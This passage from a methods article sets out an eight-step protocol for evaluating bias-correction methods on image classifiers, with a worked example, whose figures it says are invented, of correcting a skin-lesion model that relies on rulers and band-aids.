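3. Fix what each method receives. Write down the number of masks, labels and minority images, any help from a teacher, the number of settings and the computing time. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, gave seven methods the same network and the same rules for tuning, and found that results depended heavily on the tuning data. If one method receives extra information, add a baseline that uses the same information in the simplest way.

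4. Obtain labels as a user would. For a discovery claim, give people models under coded names, including one trained on the unbiased data, and a time limit. Run each correction with the labels they produce and again with the true labels. The difference is the cost of labelling errors.

5. Select without test data. Choose the settings with the labels from step 4, freeze the model, and only then open the test set.

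6. Measure with tools that the correction did not use. The main measures are accuracy in each group and the change in output between images of the same object with and without the artifact. Attribution maps and TCAV scores can help to explain a failure.

7. Test at a new site. Compare the corrected model with a copy that had the same further training without the correction. *SWiFT* (2025) tests corrected skin-lesion models on four outside collections. One of them, Fitzpatrick-17k, has 16,577 images, but another, DDI, has only 656, which is too few to study rare combinations of diagnosis and artifact.

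8. Report every run. Include the spread between runs, searches that found nothing, and cases in which the correction made the model worse.

The table shows the resources each step requires and what a team with few resources could drop first. It also separates published proposals from steps that follow from the experiments in earlier sections.

| Step | Main cost | What to drop first | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
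| 1. Claim | a few hours of discussion | nothing | proposed by Haufe and colleagues |
| 2. Biases | training on every version | some planted strengths | unflawed models as in Liu and Yang; the combination follows from earlier experiments |
| 3. Budget | computing time | settings, equally for every method | same tuning rules proposed by Shrestha and colleagues; equal information follows from earlier experiments |
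| 4. Labels | people's time | the blind search, if the claim covers only known biases | two sets of labels as in Delzer and Bender; blind search as in Adebayo and colleagues |
| 5. Selection | almost nothing | nothing | follows from earlier experiments |
| 6. Measurement | making paired images | attribution maps and TCAV | follows from earlier experiments |
| 7. New site | access to images with confirmed diagnoses | the whole step, if the claim is limited to the original site | outside data as in *SWiFT*; the uncorrected copy follows from earlier experiments |
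| 8. Reporting | repeated runs | a whole dataset, before repeated runs | follows from earlier experiments |

### A plan for rulers and band-aids

The figures in this example are invented but plausible. A hospital wants to correct a skin-lesion classifier so that it doesn't rely on the rulers and band-aids that appear in some of the hospital's photographs. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions, and band-aids are more common beside benign ones.

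| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, neither artifact | 2,720 | 680 | 100 |
| Benign, ruler | 320 | 80 | 100 |
| Benign, band-aid | 160 | 40 | 100 |
| Malignant, neither artifact | 552 | 138 | 100 |
| Malignant, ruler | 240 | 60 | 100 |
| Malignant, band-aid | 8 | 2 | 100 |

The training and validation images come from the archive. For the test, staff photograph 100 benign and 100 malignant lesions from new patients three times each: plain, with a ruler and with a band-aid. The team can then see how a real ruler changes the model's output for the same lesion, without editing any images.

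The team trains on five versions of the data. The first is the unaltered archive, and the second is an unbiased version that leaves out 175 malignant lesions with rulers and 121 benign ones with band-aids, so that each artifact is about equally common in both classes. The other three add a slight colour tint to the unbiased version. The tint appears in 60 per cent of malignant and 40 per cent of benign images in the weakest case, 75 and 25 per cent in the next, and 95 and 5 per cent in the strongest. The correlations between tint and diagnosis are about 0.15, 0.40 and 0.84. The weakest of these is close to the strongest correlation that Bissoto and colleagues found in real skin photographs. For these three versions, the team also makes tinted copies of the plain test photographs.

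The team trains five networks on each of the five versions and corrects each network with RR-ClArC, P-ClArC and DFR, trying 20 settings per method. That makes 5 × 5 × 3 × 20 = 1,500 correction runs, or 125 hours of computing at five minutes per run. As a control, the team also trains a copy of each of the 25 networks further without correction.

The procedure takes about 44 hours of people's time. Ten searchers, two for each version, spend two hours each looking for biases, for a total of 20 hours. Each searcher works on only one version, because seeing the same photograph with and without the tint would reveal what the team had planted. Labelling all 5,000 archive images for rulers and band-aids takes 14 hours at ten seconds an image, and provides the true labels for judging the search. Photographing the 200 test lesions takes 10 hours at three minutes each.

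Before training, the team writes down what will count as failure. A correction fails if, on average over the five networks, it does any of the following:

- it recovers less than half of the accuracy lost to rulers on benign lesions, or less than half of that lost to band-aids on malignant ones;
- it scores more than 2 points below the control copy on 1,000 ordinary photographs from another hospital, half of them malignant;
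- it lowers accuracy on the plain test photographs by more than 2 points when applied to the networks trained on the unbiased version.

The discovery claim fails if fewer than five of the eight searchers with a biased version name one of its known biases. The team also reports every false alarm from the two searchers with the unbiased version.

Suppose that, for the control copies, a ruler lowers accuracy on benign lesions from 90 to 74 per cent, and a band-aid lowers accuracy on malignant lesions from 84 to 70 per cent. The correction raises accuracy to 88 per cent with rulers and 72 per cent with band-aids. It has recovered 14 of the 16 points lost to rulers but only 2 of the 14 lost to band-aids, so it fails. Averaging the two recovered shares gives 51 per cent, which would hide how little the correction helped with band-aids.

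With 100 lesions per group, only large differences are clear. If the correction changed the answer for six malignant lesions with band-aids, four for the better and two for the worse, the 2-point gain would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The true gain would probably be below the 7 points required, but the upper end of that range is close to 7.

A smaller plan could test two methods with ten settings on the archive as it is, the unbiased version and the version with the middle strength of tint. That takes 300 correction runs, or 25 hours of computing. Leaving out the blind search reduces people's time to 24 hours, but the plan can then support only a claim about known biases. The photographs of each lesion with and without the artifacts are worth keeping, because they measure the effect of real rulers and band-aids more directly than any other part of the plan.

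### Collecting more images instead

A correction method should also be compared with simply changing the data. The easiest option in this plan is to train on the unbiased version, which loses 296 of the 4,000 training images. This requires artifact labels for the whole training set, and the network can still memorise the eight malignant lesions with band-aids.

Selecting training images more carefully may also be enough. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, score images by how difficult their valid and spurious features are to learn. They report that ordinary training on the selected images, as little as 10 per cent of the original data, beat leading correction methods. Their method needs no group labels.

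The other option is to collect the missing images. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that collecting more data for the group a model served badly reduced the gap more than repeating the existing samples. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, DFR also gained most on the dataset with the most minority images.

Whether collecting more images is practical depends on how they arise. Only 10 of the hospital's 5,000 archive images show a malignant lesion with a band-aid, so collecting 100 more from routine work would take about 50,000 photographs. If staff instead place a band-aid beside the lesion and take one extra photograph, they need only 100 patients with malignant lesions and less than two hours of work. At ten such patients a week, this would take ten weeks. Staff can't stage a photograph from a scanner the hospital has replaced, and for a rare disease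 there may not be enough patients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) notes that the best use of a limited budget depends on the cost of data from each group and on whether the features relate to the outcome in the same way across groups.

New images can also add errors. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) reports that when the labels were biased, more data widened the true accuracy gap between men and women. The hospital should therefore use biopsy results to label the new lesions. It should also photograph benign and malignant lesions with the same camera. If all the new malignant images came from one clinic, the network could learn to recognise that clinic, much as Zech and colleagues' networks recognised hospitals.

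To compare bias correction with collecting more photographs, the team can train on the archive plus 25, 50 or 100 staged photographs of malignant lesions with band-aids, from patients who are not in the test set. If a correction does no better than 25 extra photographs, it saves the hospital two or three weeks of waiting and less than half an hour of photography. The correction could still be worthwhile where collecting photographs is impossible.

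### Natural biases without ground truth

One objection to testing on natural biases is that nobody knows the right answer. For the planted tint, researchers can compare the corrected network with one trained without the tint. No such network exists for rulers, because nobody can list everything else that the photographs with rulers have in common, so a low score is harder to interpret.

Photographing the same lesion with and without a ruler answers part of this objection. The lesion and the patient stay the same, so a consistent change in the diagnosis must come from the ruler or the way staff took the picture. But staff may place a ruler more neatly for a test than in routine work, which would make the test artifacts staged, unlike the natural ones in the training data. Edited images are less reliable. *UNMASK* warns that removing one pattern from a text can also remove others that occur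 with it, so the measured effect is only an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

Experts can also help. Bender and colleagues published the Follicles images with masks of both the valid and the spurious features, so others can check attribution maps against a natural bias. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* plants an artificial attribute under controlled conditions to estimate the largest performance loss each natural shortcut could cause.

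None of these answers covers biases that nobody has listed. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that a network relied on dark corners in skin images only after they had corrected it for coloured patches. Testing at a new site can show that such biases exist but cannot identify them. Tests with planted artifacts also miss them, because the ground truth covers only the artifact the experimenters added.
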